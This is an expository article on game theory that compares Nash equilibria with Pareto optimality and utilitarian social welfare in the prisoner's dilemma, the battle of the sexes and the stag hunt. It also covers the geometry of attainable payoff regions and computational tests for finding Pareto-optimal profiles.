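# Pareto Optimality and Social Welfare in Non-Cooperative Games

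## Games, utility profiles and what makes one outcome better than another

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people or organisations, called players, each make a choice, and the result for each player depends on everyone's choices. The non-cooperative branch covers players who decide separately. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, ruled out coalitions and communication. Textbooks now use a broader definition. Bonanno (2015) also includes situations in which the players can talk but cannot sign binding contracts, such as an industry where antitrust law forbids firms to agree on prices.

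Game theorists usually try to predict what players will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player has a reason to change alone. They have two standard tools for judging how good an outcome is for the players as a group. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. A social welfare function combines all the players' utilities into a single number, most simply their sum, so that an observer can rank any two outcomes. The predicted outcome is often not the best one for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, each player's best choice leads to an outcome that both like less than another available one.

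### Players, strategies and utilities

A game is described by its players, the strategies open to each, and each player's utility from every combination of strategies. Bonanno uses the British television show *Golden Balls* to show why utilities must be specified separately from the prizes. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, they get $50,000 each; if only one steals, that contestant takes $100,000; if both steal, neither gets anything. These rules don't determine what Sarah should do, because her choice also depends on her preferences. If she cares only about her own money, she never does worse by stealing. If she likes the equal division best, and would rather see Steven take the money than nobody, she does better by splitting, whatever he does. Utilities are meant to reflect everything that affects a player's ranking of the outcomes,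 including fairness and concern for others. Pointing out that decent people would care about each other therefore doesn't resolve a troubling game, because people with those concerns would have different utilities and so be playing a different game.

A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. The utilities the players get from it form its utility profile. With two players, the utility profile is a pair of numbers, or a point in the plane.

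Three small games serve as running examples. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's utility comes first.

In the original story of the **prisoner's dilemma**, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent (C) or defect by confessing (D).

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the **battle of the sexes**, a couple want to see a film together, but player 1 prefers film A and player 2 prefers film B. The utilities come from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's course slides, *Pareto Optimality*.

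| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

**Stag hunt.** Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. When the players randomise separately, the probability of each cell is the product of the probabilities of its row and column, and a player's expected utility is the average of their utilities across the cells, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes player 1 chooses film A with probability p and player 2 chooses it with probability q. Player 1's expected utility is then 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and player 2's is pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). If each player tosses their own fair coin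 to choose a film, every cell has probability 1/4 and each player expects 3/4. If they both follow the same coin toss, so that they always choose the same film, each expects 1.5. The set of achievable utility profiles therefore depends on how the players can randomise.

Averages of this kind only make sense if the numbers represent more than a ranking. Bonanno points out that utilities of 10 and 5 give the same ranking as 100 and −25. When outcomes depend on chance, the players must also have consistent preferences between gambles, which the gaps between the numbers then represent. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, player 1 is indifferent between a certain 3 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 0.

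The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. Game theorists call replacing a player's utility u with au + c, where a is any positive number and c is any constant, a positive affine transformation. Because probabilities add up to one, this multiplies every expected utility by a and then adds c. The difference in expected utility between any two of the player's strategies is therefore multiplied by a and keeps its sign, so whichever strategy was best is still best.

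The constant added to a player's utility can even vary with what the opponents do without affecting choices within a game. For example, adding 10 to all of player 1's payoffs in one column doesn't change how she compares the rows in that column. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that among transformations that alter each player's utility cell by cell, only scaling by a positive constant combined with such shifts leaves the equilibria of every game unchanged.

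### Nash equilibrium

A strategy profile s is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only his or her own strategy. This means that uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy t available to i, where s₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone except i. It is enough to check pure strategies for t, since the expected utility of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected utilities of pure ones and cannot exceed the largest of them.

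Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Without mixed strategies, a game may have no equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match while player 2 wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

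All three running examples do have pure equilibria, which one can find by letting player 1 compare the cells within a column and player 2 the cells within a row:

- In the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is (D, D). Defecting pays each player more against a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and more against a defector (1 rather than 0), so no mixed equilibrium exists either.
- In the battle of the sexes (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria. Whoever switches films alone ends up with 0.
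- In the stag hunt (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both equilibria. A hunter who leaves the stag gets 8 instead of 9, and one who goes after it alone gets 0 instead of 7.

The last two games each have a further equilibrium in mixed strategies.

### Where the Pareto criterion came from

Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer who became professor of political economy at Lausanne, set out to show that free competition serves a society best. *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) describes his several attempts. In his first proof, published in 1894, Pareto added together the satisfactions of different people. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions cannot be added. Pareto then reworked the proof around whether those who gain from a change could compensate those who lose.

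By the time of his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), Pareto had defined the maximum for a society without using a sum. The members of a society are at the maximum when any small move away from their position must benefit some of them and harm others. He had also given up part of his original hope, because he now thought pure economics could not decide whether private property or collectivism was the better way to reach such a position.

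The name "Pareto optimum" came later, and *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) traces it to a 1950 book by the economist Ian Little. Economists have gradually moved to "Pareto-efficiency" since the 1970s, according to *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency* (Berthonnet and Delclite, 2015), which is based on a search of some 10,000 publications. The newer term is arguably better, since a game can have many Pareto-optimal profiles, some of them very bad for one player.

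The Pareto criterion entered game theory through the study of bargaining. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) treated a bargain as a two-person game in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. One of its assumptions was that rational bargainers would settle on an agreement that they could not both improve. Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games, where players choose separately and have no agreement to settle on, makes no such assumption. One of its examples has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players could get 1 but both get −1 in equilibrium. Nash listed the equilibrium as the solution without remarking that both players could do better. In non-cooperative games, the Pareto criterion is a standard that an outside observer applies. Jackson and colleagues introduce it this way, with an observer who wants to call some outcomes better than others without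 ranking one player's interests above another's.

### Pareto dominance and Pareto optimality

A profile s Pareto-dominates a profile t if every player is at least as well off in s and at least one is strictly better off, that is, if uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(t) for all i and uⱼ(s) > uⱼ(t) for some j. Bonanno calls this weak Pareto superiority. The strong form, which he calls strict Pareto superiority, requires every player to be strictly better off. "Pareto dominance" without an adjective normally means the weak form.

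Another of Nash's 1951 examples shows where the two differ. Each player has a generous strategy, which gives the other player 1, and a mean one, which gives the other player 0; neither has any effect on the chooser's own utility. If both are generous the utilities are 1, 1. If only player 1 is generous they are 0, 1. The first profile dominates the second in the weak form but not in the strong, because player 2 has 1 in both. (Every profile of this game is an equilibrium, including the one where both get 0, since nobody can gain or lose by his or her own choice.)

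A profile is Pareto-optimal if no attainable profile dominates it, and weakly Pareto-optimal if no attainable profile is strictly better for every player. The profile with utilities 0, 1 is weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal. The distinction does not matter for the pure profiles of the three running examples, because no player in them is indifferent between two different utility profiles.

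One always has to state which profiles count as attainable. Here, only the four pure profiles of the prisoner's dilemma count as attainable.

| Profile | Utilities | Dominated by | Who gains by switching alone | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 3, 3 | none | either player | 6 |
| (C, D) | 0, 5 | none | player 1 | 5 |
| (D, C) | 5, 0 | none | player 2 | 5 |
| (D, D) | 1, 1 | (C, C) | nobody | 2 |

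Three of the game's four profiles are Pareto optimal. At (C, D), player 2 gets 5, the highest possible payoff, and would get less at any other profile. The same is true of player 1 at (D, C). Moving from (C, C) to either of these profiles raises one player's payoff to 5 but lowers the other's to 0, and moving to (D, D) lowers both to 1. The fourth profile, (D, D), is the game's only equilibrium, but it is not Pareto optimal because both players do better at (C, C).

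An equilibrium can be Pareto dominated because the two definitions compare a profile with different alternatives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium test compares (D, D) only with (C, D) and (D, C), the two profiles that a single player can bring about. It leaves out (C, C), because both players would have to change strategy at once to get there. Pareto dominance compares whole profiles, however many players have to move to get from one to the other. With ten players and two strategies each, the equilibrium test compares a pure profile with ten others, while the Pareto test compares it with all 1,023 others.

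The equilibrium and Pareto tests also use different information about the players, as Tewolde's column-by-column shifts show. If we subtract 3 from player 1's utility wherever player 2 cooperates, and 3 from player 2's wherever player 1 cooperates, each player's comparison of C with D stays the same, so (D, D) is still the only equilibrium. But the utilities are now 0, 0 at (C, C), 0, 2 at (C, D), 2, 0 at (D, C) and 1, 1 at (D, D), so mutual defection has become Pareto-optimal and mutual cooperation is the only dominated profile. How much a player benefits from the other player's choice doesn't affect the equilibrium, but here it changes which profiles are Pareto-optimal. An ordinary change of scale, with one constant per player, cannot do this because it preserves each player's ranking of the profiles.

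### Socially optimal profiles

Pareto dominance leaves many pairs of profiles unranked. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, neither (C, C) nor (C, D) dominates the other. A social welfare function ranks all profiles. *Introduction to Network Models*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Ajorlou, uses the common definition that a profile is socially optimal if it maximises the sum of the players' utilities. Any such profile is also Pareto-optimal, because a profile that dominated it would have a larger sum. However, a Pareto-optimal profile need not be socially optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, (C, D) is Pareto-optimal, but its utilities sum to 5, while those of (C, C) sum to 6.

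In the stag hunt, the sum of utilities is largest when both players hunt the stag, at 18, against 14 when both hunt hares. In the battle of the sexes, the two equilibria tie at 3, but that tie depends on the units. Multiplying player 1's utilities by ten would not change how she plays, but the sums would become 21 for film A and 12 for film B. Jackson and colleagues compare this difficulty to looking for the outcome with the most revenue without knowing the currency of each payment. Adding utilities assumes that different players' payoffs are comparable. Nash saw no need for that assumption, and neither equilibrium nor Pareto dominance requires it.

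## Drawing the set of utility profiles a game allows

Before looking for undominated profiles or maximising a sum, one has to know which utility profiles the players can bring about. For a two-player game a drawing gives the answer, in three steps:

1. Plot the utility profile of each pure strategy profile as a point, with player 1's utility on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis.
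2. Decide how the players can randomise. They may have to choose definite actions, they may each randomise separately, or they may act on a random event that they both observe, such as a coin toss.
3. Draw the region that this kind of randomising allows.

The pure set is the plotted points. The independent region consists of the expected utility profiles that the players can reach by mixing independently. The correlated region consists of those they can reach by correlated strategies, which can be any probability distribution over the pure profiles. Expected utilities are weighted averages and a correlated strategy can use any weights, so the correlated region is the convex hull of the plotted points. With two players, this is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around pins at the points.

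Each of these sets contains the one before. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single action, and independent mixing is a correlated strategy in which the probability of each action profile is the product of the players' individual probabilities. In *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points*, Tu and Juang (2017) call the independent region "noncooperative" and the correlated region "cooperative". They prove that the independent region is closed, bounded and connected, though it may be far from convex.

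The story behind a game usually determines which region applies. Suspects in separate rooms can't base their choices on a shared coin flip, but a couple planning an evening can. If the couple go out often, they don't need a coin. Rosinger, in *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation*, points out that two players who agree to take (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally often will average 1.5 each. The drawing doesn't show whether they would keep to the agreement.

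### The battle of the sexes

The four pure profiles give three points: (2, 1) when both choose film A, (1, 2) when both choose film B, and (0, 0) when they choose differently. The correlated region is the triangle with these corners.

For the independent region, let p and q again be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose film A. Put a = pq for the probability that both choose A, and b = (1 − p)(1 − q) for the probability that both choose B. The expected utilities are then 2a + b for player 1 and a + 2b for player 2. A shared random device can produce any non-negative a and b that add up to at most 1. Separate randomising is more restrictive. The geometric mean of two non-negative numbers never exceeds their ordinary average, so

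√(pq) ≤ (p + q)/2 and √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ 1 − (p + q)/2.

Adding the two inequalities gives

√a + √b ≤ 1,

with equality exactly when p = q. Every non-negative pair a, b that satisfies this condition is also attainable. The required p and q have product a and sum 1 + a − b, which makes them the two roots of t² − (1 + a − b)t + a = 0. Those roots are real and lie between 0 and 1 precisely when √a + √b ≤ 1.

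The curved part of the boundary therefore comes from the profiles in which both players choose film A with the same probability.

| p = q | Player 1's expected utility | Player 2's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1.1875 | 0.6875 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0.6875 | 1.1875 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

The curve is part of a parabola. It runs from (2, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 2), and at each end it is tangent to the side of the triangle that joins that endpoint to the origin. The region looks like a boomerang with two sharp tips. Its area is 1/2 and the triangle's is 3/2, so without a shared coin the couple can't reach two thirds of the area they could reach with one.

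The point (1.5, 1.5), which the couple reach by following the same coin toss, lies in the missing part. It requires a = b = 1/2, and √(1/2) + √(1/2) is about 1.41, which is more than 1. If they randomise separately and want equal expected utilities, the most they can get is 0.75 each, by each tossing a fair coin.

One can also draw the region with a ruler. If player 1's probability p is fixed and player 2's probability q rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility profile moves in a straight line from (1 − p, 2 − 2p), on one side of the triangle, to (2p, p), on another. With p = 1/2, for example, the line runs from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5). Drawing these lines for many values of p fills the independent region, and the parabola appears as the curve that all the lines touch.

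### Why independent mixing loses nothing in the prisoner's dilemma

The four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma give the utility profiles (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1), and their convex hull is a quadrilateral with these points as corners. For any fixed strategy of player 1, varying player 2's probability of cooperating moves the utility profile along a line segment. If player 1 always defects, this segment is the side from (1, 1) to (5, 0). If player 1 always cooperates, it is the opposite side, from (0, 5) to (3, 3). As player 1's probability of cooperating rises from 0 to 1, the segment sweeps from the first side to the second and covers the whole quadrilateral. The players can therefore reach every point of the correlated region without coordinating.

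The two games differ in which pairs of profiles form the sides of the hull. Barring ties, independent mixing reaches the points between the ends of a side only if the profiles at those ends differ in just one player's action. That player can then reach every point between the ends by mixing between the two actions while the other player's action stays fixed. If both actions differ, as they do between (A, A) and (B, B), independent mixing that gives both profiles positive probability also gives positive probability to (A, B) and (B, A). An average of plotted points lies on a side of the hull only if every point with positive weight lies on that side, so these two additional profiles move the average off it.

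The geometric description in Portakal and Sturmfels's *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) makes this rule easy to picture. In a two-player game with two actions each, a probability distribution over the four pure profiles is a point in a tetrahedron with one profile at each corner. Independent mixing yields only the distributions in which the probabilities of (A, A) and (B, B) have the same product as those of (A, B) and (B, A), and these form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, plotting utility profiles projects the tetrahedron onto the plane. The correlated region is the projection of the whole tetrahedron, and the independent region is the projection of the curved surface.

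The surface contains the four edges of the tetrahedron that join profiles differing in one player's action. It touches the other two edges only at their ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shadows of those two edges are the diagonals of the quadrilateral, and the surface's shadow includes the whole outline. In the battle of the sexes, the shadow of the edge from (A, A) to (B, B) is the outer side of the triangle, from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the independent region includes only the endpoints of that side.

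In the stag hunt, the missing side is at the bottom left. The points (9, 9), (0, 8) and (8, 0) are the corners of a triangle, and (7, 7) lies inside it. The side from (0, 8) to (8, 0) joins the two profiles in which one hunter goes after the stag alone, and each hunter's action differs between these profiles. The hunters could get 4 each on average by tossing a shared coin to decide which of them goes after the stag. They cannot do this by randomising separately, but they have little apparent reason to want it, since hunting the stag together gives them 9 each.

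Ties complicate the rule in two ways. Several profiles may have the same utilities, as the two mismatched profiles do in the battle of the sexes. It is then enough that some pair of profiles with the right utilities differs in one action. A third point may also lie on the side between its ends. One of Tu and Juang's examples has two rows and three columns:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
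| **Top** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |

The upper side of the hull runs from (0, 2) through (2, 2) to (3, 2). Player 2 can reach every point from (2, 2) to (3, 2) by mixing Middle and Right while player 1 plays Bottom. Independent mixing reaches no point between (0, 2) and (2, 2). In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every plotted point lies on a single line. The independent region is then the whole segment between the outermost points, because it is connected and contains both endpoints.

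### Corners and supporting lines

The boundary of an independent region can be complicated, but its corners are easy to find. Tu and Juang define an extreme point of a set as a point of the set that does not lie strictly inside any line segment contained in the set. The extreme points of a convex polygon are its corners. The definition also works for sets that are not convex, but only segments that lie entirely in the set count. In the game above, (2, 2) lies between two other points of the independent region, (0, 2) and (3, 2), but it is an extreme point because the region doesn't contain the whole segment between them.

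Their central theorem is that every extreme point of the correlated region is also an extreme point of the independent region, and every extreme point of the independent region is the utility profile of some pure strategy profile. The correlated region is the convex hull of the pure strategy profiles' utility profiles, so its extreme points are among those finitely many points. They are also extreme in the independent region because every line segment in that region also lies in the correlated region.

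Every extreme point of the independent region is the utility profile of some pure strategy profile. Suppose the players reach an extreme point v with mixed strategies, and consider one player who mixes. That player's strategy is a weighted average of one action and a mix of the remaining actions in their existing proportions, with both weights positive. With everyone else's strategy held fixed, v is the same weighted average of the utility profiles that these two alternatives give. The player can reach any point on the segment between those utility profiles by changing the weights, so the independent region contains the whole segment. Since v is an extreme point, both alternatives must give v, and the player can switch to the single action without changing anyone's utility. Repeating this for each player who mixes leaves a pure profile with utilities v.

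The converse fails in the stag hunt. The pure profile (Hare, Hare) gives the point (7, 7), which lies in the interior of both regions. The hunters can also reach this point by each going for the stag with probability 3/4.

A finite game has finitely many pure profiles, so its independent region has finitely many extreme points. The boundary therefore cannot curve outwards, because every point on an outward curve would be extreme. Tu and Juang illustrate this by saying that the region may look like a boomerang but never like an ice cream cone. Any curved part of the boundary must bend inwards, as the parabola does in the battle of the sexes.

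They also prove that the two regions have the same supporting lines. A supporting line touches a region and has the whole region on one side. A ruler that slides towards the drawing from outside without turning meets both regions at the same moment, because a half-plane that contains a set of points also contains their convex hull. At that moment the ruler touches at least one pure profile, whatever its angle. Shared randomising therefore cannot raise the largest attainable sum of utilities, or of utilities multiplied by fixed weights.

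Supporting lines cannot locate every corner of an independent region, though. Tu and Juang give a game with three actions each, in which the players get (4, 4), (8, 2) or (2, 8) if they choose matching actions and (0, 0) otherwise. The independent region has a spike ending at (4, 4). If the players use a shared fair coin to choose between the other two matching profiles, they get (5, 5) on average, so (4, 4) is an interior point of the correlated region and no supporting line passes through it.

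### Carfì's method

In many games, players choose from a continuous range, such as a price or a level of investment. Carfì (2009), in *Payoff space in C1-games*, shows how to draw the attainable region when each player chooses a number from an interval and the utilities are smooth functions of these numbers. The method also covers independent mixing in games where each player has two actions, because each player then chooses a probability between 0 and 1.

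With two players the possible pairs of choices (x, y) form a rectangle. The utilities send each pair to a point in the plane, and the Jacobian determinant measures how this map stretches or shrinks small areas near the pair:

J = (∂u₁/∂x)(∂u₂/∂y) − (∂u₁/∂y)(∂u₂/∂x).

If a pair (x, y) is inside the rectangle and J is not zero there, small changes in x and y can move the utility profile in any direction, so the profile is an interior point of the region. Boundary points can therefore come only from the edges of the rectangle or from pairs where J = 0. Carfì's method is to plot the images of both.

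In the battle of the sexes, J = 3(p − q), which is zero when p = q. The method recovers the parabola without using the inequality between means. In the prisoner's dilemma, with p and q as the probabilities of cooperating, J = 5(p + q − 3), which is always negative because p + q is at most 2. The images of the square's edges therefore form the whole boundary.

The plotted curves are only candidates for the boundary, because some may run through the interior. In the stag hunt, with p and q as the probabilities of hunting the stag, J = 48 − 64(p + q), which is zero when p + q = 3/4. This gives a curve from (1.75, 7.75) through (5.875, 5.875) to (7.75, 1.75). The edges of the square give four line segments, two of which meet at (7, 7). The parts of these two segments between the curve's ends and (7, 7) lie inside the region. These curves and segments divide the plane into pieces, and testing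 one point in each piece is enough to sort the candidates. No boundary passes through the middle of a piece, so each piece is either entirely attainable or entirely unattainable.

Carfì works through a family of games in which the region changes shape. Three pure profiles give (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The fourth, in which both players switch from the actions that give (0, 0), gives (c, d), where c and d lie between 0 and 1. If c + d is greater than 1, J is never zero and the region is a full quadrilateral. If c + d is less than 1, part of the boundary is curved. For instance, when c = d = 1/4, the upper boundary runs straight from (0, 1) to (1/12, 3/4), curves through (1/3, 1/3) to (3/4, 1/12), and then runs straight to (1, 0). The shape changes as c + d falls below 1, when (c, d) crosses the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). This line joins the payoffs of two profiles that differ in both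 actions, and it turns from a diagonal of the hull into one of its sides.

*A model of coopetitive games and the Greek crisis* (Carfì and Schilirò, 2011) gives an example with truly continuous choices. In the part of the model without cooperation, Germany chooses its consumption x and Greece its investment y, both between 0 and 1. Germany's utility is x + 1/(1 + x) and Greece's is (1 + m)y, where m is a positive constant. Each country's utility depends only on its own choice, so the region is the rectangle with Germany's utility between 1 and 1.5 and Greece's between 0 and 1 + m. J is zero when x = 0, but the paper reports that it is never zero because of a sign error in the derivative of 1/(1 + x). The rectangle is still correct, because x = 0 is an edge of the square and the method plots the edges anyway.

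If the utilities have kinks, the candidates must also include the images of the points where the utility functions are not well behaved. *An Algorithm for payoff space in C1 parametric games* (Carfì, Ricciardello and Agreste, 2011) adds these images. At a jump, one would also have to plot the values that the utilities approach from either side.

Carfì's theorem requires as many strategic variables as utilities, so it doesn't apply directly when a player mixes three or more actions. But such two-player games can be reduced to smaller ones. If player 2's mixed strategy at any boundary point of the independent region is held fixed, the utility profiles that player 1 can reach form a polygon (or a segment or a point) inside the region. The boundary point must lie on the edge of this polygon, so player 1 needs at most two actions to reach it. The same argument then applies to player 2. One can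 therefore draw the candidates for every smaller game that keeps two actions per player, and test the pieces as before. When each player has three actions, there are nine such smaller games.

### Three or more players

With three players, utility profiles are points in three-dimensional space, the correlated region is a solid with flat faces, and supporting planes replace supporting lines. Tu and Juang's theorems hold for any number of players. Carfì's theorem does too, and for three players it uses the faces of a cube of strategies instead of the edges of a square. But the rule about sides is no longer enough to show whether independent mixing fills the hull.

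Carfì's three-player example illustrates this. Each player i chooses a number xᵢ between −1 and 1, and the utilities are x₁x₂ for player 1, x₂x₃ for player 2 and −x₃x₁ for player 3. Each utility is linear in each player's number, so the region is the same if the players can choose only −1 or 1 but randomise independently. The convex hull of the pure profiles is a tetrahedron with corners (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Independent mixing reaches all six edges but no point inside any of the four faces. Barring ties, independent mixing can fill a triangular face only if the profiles at its three corners differ in a single player's action, which requires that player to have at least three actions.

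The product of the three utilities is −(x₁x₂x₃)², which is never positive, so the players cannot all have a positive expected utility if they randomise separately. With a shared random device, each can expect 1/3 if player 2 always chooses 1 and players 1 and 3 use the device to choose (1, 1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability.

Player 2 doesn't need to see the device in this scheme. So with three or more players, step 2 of the procedure has answers between fully separate and fully shared randomising, because some players may coordinate while others act alone. Portakal and Sturmfels describe such arrangements by listing which players' choices are statistically independent of each other. If one player acts independently of a pair who coordinate, the attainable region contains the independent region and lies within the correlated one. Drawing it requires knowing the utilities and who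 can communicate with whom.

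## Finding the Pareto-optimal profiles

A plot of the attainable region shows whether any point in it is Pareto-optimal. A horizontal and a vertical line through the point form a quadrant above and to the right of it, which contains every utility profile that is at least as good for both players. The point is Pareto-optimal exactly when this quadrant, including its edges, contains no other attainable point.

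In the prisoner's dilemma, (3, 3) lies above and to the right of (1, 1), so mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal. If the players can randomise, the upper boundary of the region of attainable payoffs slopes down from (0, 5) through (3, 3) to (5, 0), and every point on it is Pareto-optimal. In the stag hunt, every other attainable point lies below and to the left of (9, 9), so (9, 9) is the only Pareto-optimal point.

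The test for weak Pareto optimality uses the quadrant without its edges, so the two tests give different answers where the region has a flat top or a vertical right-hand side. In Nash's game of generous and mean strategies, the payoffs from mixed strategies fill the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Moving right along the top side raises player 1's payoff without changing player 2's, so (1, 1) dominates every other point there. But no attainable point is higher than the top side, so all of its points are weakly Pareto-optimal. The same goes for the right-hand side.

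A flat top can also have gaps, as in the game with two rows and three columns from the previous section. Every attainable point on that flat top is weakly Pareto-optimal, but only (3, 2) is Pareto-optimal.

Tu and Juang prove a shortcut for ruling out Pareto-optimal points in two-player games with finitely many actions and independent mixing. If attainable points below and to the right of a point v approach v along a curve that is horizontal at v, then v is not Pareto-optimal. If it were, the boundary would have to bulge outwards near v, which the boundary of the region attainable by independent mixing never does. The result can fail in games with continuous strategies. For example, if the attainable region is a disc, its highest point is Pareto-optimal even though the boundary is horizontal there.

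Enlarging the attainable region can only make the test for Pareto optimality harder to pass, because each profile is compared with more alternatives. Each kind of region also needs its own method of calculation.

### Sorting a finite list

If only pure profiles count and there are two players, one can sort the profiles and go through them once. Put them in order of player 1's utility, highest first, and break ties by player 2's utility, again highest first. Then go down the list and remember the highest utility for player 2 so far. Keep a profile if it beats that figure, or if it has exactly the same utilities as the last profile kept. Discard it otherwise. For the prisoner's dilemma the sweep looks like this:

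| Utilities | Player 2's best so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | none | keep |
| 3, 3 | 0 | keep |
| 1, 1 | 3 | discard |
| 0, 5 | 3 | keep |

The method works because a profile that dominates another always comes earlier in the list. The dominating profile either gives player 1 a higher utility, or gives player 1 the same utility and player 2 a higher one.

In large games, sorting requires far fewer comparisons than checking every pair. Two players with 100 actions each have 10,000 pure profiles, which form about 50 million pairs. Sorting the profiles takes about 130,000 comparisons, and the sweep adds one more per profile. With three or more players, a single running maximum is no longer enough, but comparing every pair still works.

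### A linear programme for correlated strategies

A correlated strategy can dominate a profile that no pure profile dominates, so the sweep is not enough for the correlated region. To test a utility profile v, one can search for a better mixture directly. Let λₛ be the probability that the mixture gives to pure profile s, and let eᵢ be player i's gain over v. The problem is to maximise

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

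subject to

Σₛ λₛuᵢ(s) = vᵢ + eᵢ for every player i, Σₛ λₛ = 1, and all λₛ, eᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. If the maximum is zero, v is Pareto-optimal. If it is positive, the solution is a mixture that dominates v. That mixture is Pareto-optimal, since anything that dominated it would give a larger total gain. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) uses a similar test for lotteries when only people's rankings of the alternatives are known.

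In Tu and Juang's game with the spike at (4, 4), the maximum total gain for v = (4, 4) is 2, which a shared coin toss between (8, 2) and (2, 8) achieves. (4, 4) is still Pareto-optimal when players mix independently, because randomising separately over those two profiles gives them (0, 0) too often.

Every linear programme has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to choose a weight of at least 1 for each player so as to minimise the gap between the largest weighted sum of utilities at any pure profile and the weighted sum at v. If the gap is zero, no attainable profile has a larger weighted sum than v. So v is Pareto-optimal in the correlated region exactly when it maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) and *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) both rely on this fact.

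Anyone can use the weights to verify by hand that a profile is Pareto-optimal. For (C, D) in the prisoner's dilemma, weights of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2 work, because the weighted sum is 10 at (C, D), compared with 9 at (C, C), 5 at (D, C) and 3 at (D, D).

Whether a mixture is Pareto-optimal depends only on its support, the set of pure profiles to which it gives positive probability. The mixture's weighted sum is an average of the weighted sums of those profiles, so it reaches the maximum only if every profile in the support does. Any other mixture of the same profiles then reaches it too, so a single check is enough for all of them.

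With two players, the frontier is the part of the convex hull's upper boundary that runs from the best point for player 1 (the highest, if several tie) to the best point for player 2 (the furthest right, if several tie). If these are the same point, that point is the entire frontier.

### A first-order condition for continuous strategies

Suppose now that each player chooses a number from a range and that the utilities are smooth functions of these numbers. The gradient ∇uᵢ lists the rates at which player i's utility changes as each player's choice increases. If the players change their choices by a small vector d, player i's utility changes by about ∇uᵢ · d. If ∇uᵢ · d is positive for every i, a small enough step in the direction d makes every player better off. So no such direction exists at a Pareto-optimal profile where every choice is strictly inside its range.

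This has a consequence for the gradients themselves. Consider all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the zero vector is not among these averages, let g be the shortest one. The set of averages is convex and g is its nearest point to the origin, so ∇uᵢ · g is at least |g|² for every player. Moving in the direction g would then help everyone. At an interior optimum that is impossible, so the zero vector must be one of the averages:

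w₁∇u₁ + w₂∇u₂ + … + wₙ∇uₙ = 0, with all wᵢ ≥ 0 and not all zero.

*Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) obtains the same condition from Gordan's theorem, a result about systems of linear inequalities. The length of g measures how far a profile is from satisfying the condition, and algorithms can use g as a direction of improvement.

As an example, let two neighbours do amounts x and y of work on a shared garden, with utilities x + y − x² and x + y − y². Each neighbour's own best choice is 1/2, whatever the other does, and this gives both 3/4. The gradients at that profile are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their shortest average is (1/2, 1/2), so both gain if both work a little more. The first-order condition is

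w₁(1 − 2x) + w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂(1 − 2y) = 0.

Eliminating the weights gives (2x − 1)(2y − 1) = 1, with x and y both above 1/2. Equal weights give x = y = 1, and each neighbour gets a utility of 1. If player 2's weight is twice player 1's, then x = 3/2 and y = 3/4, so player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets about 1.69.

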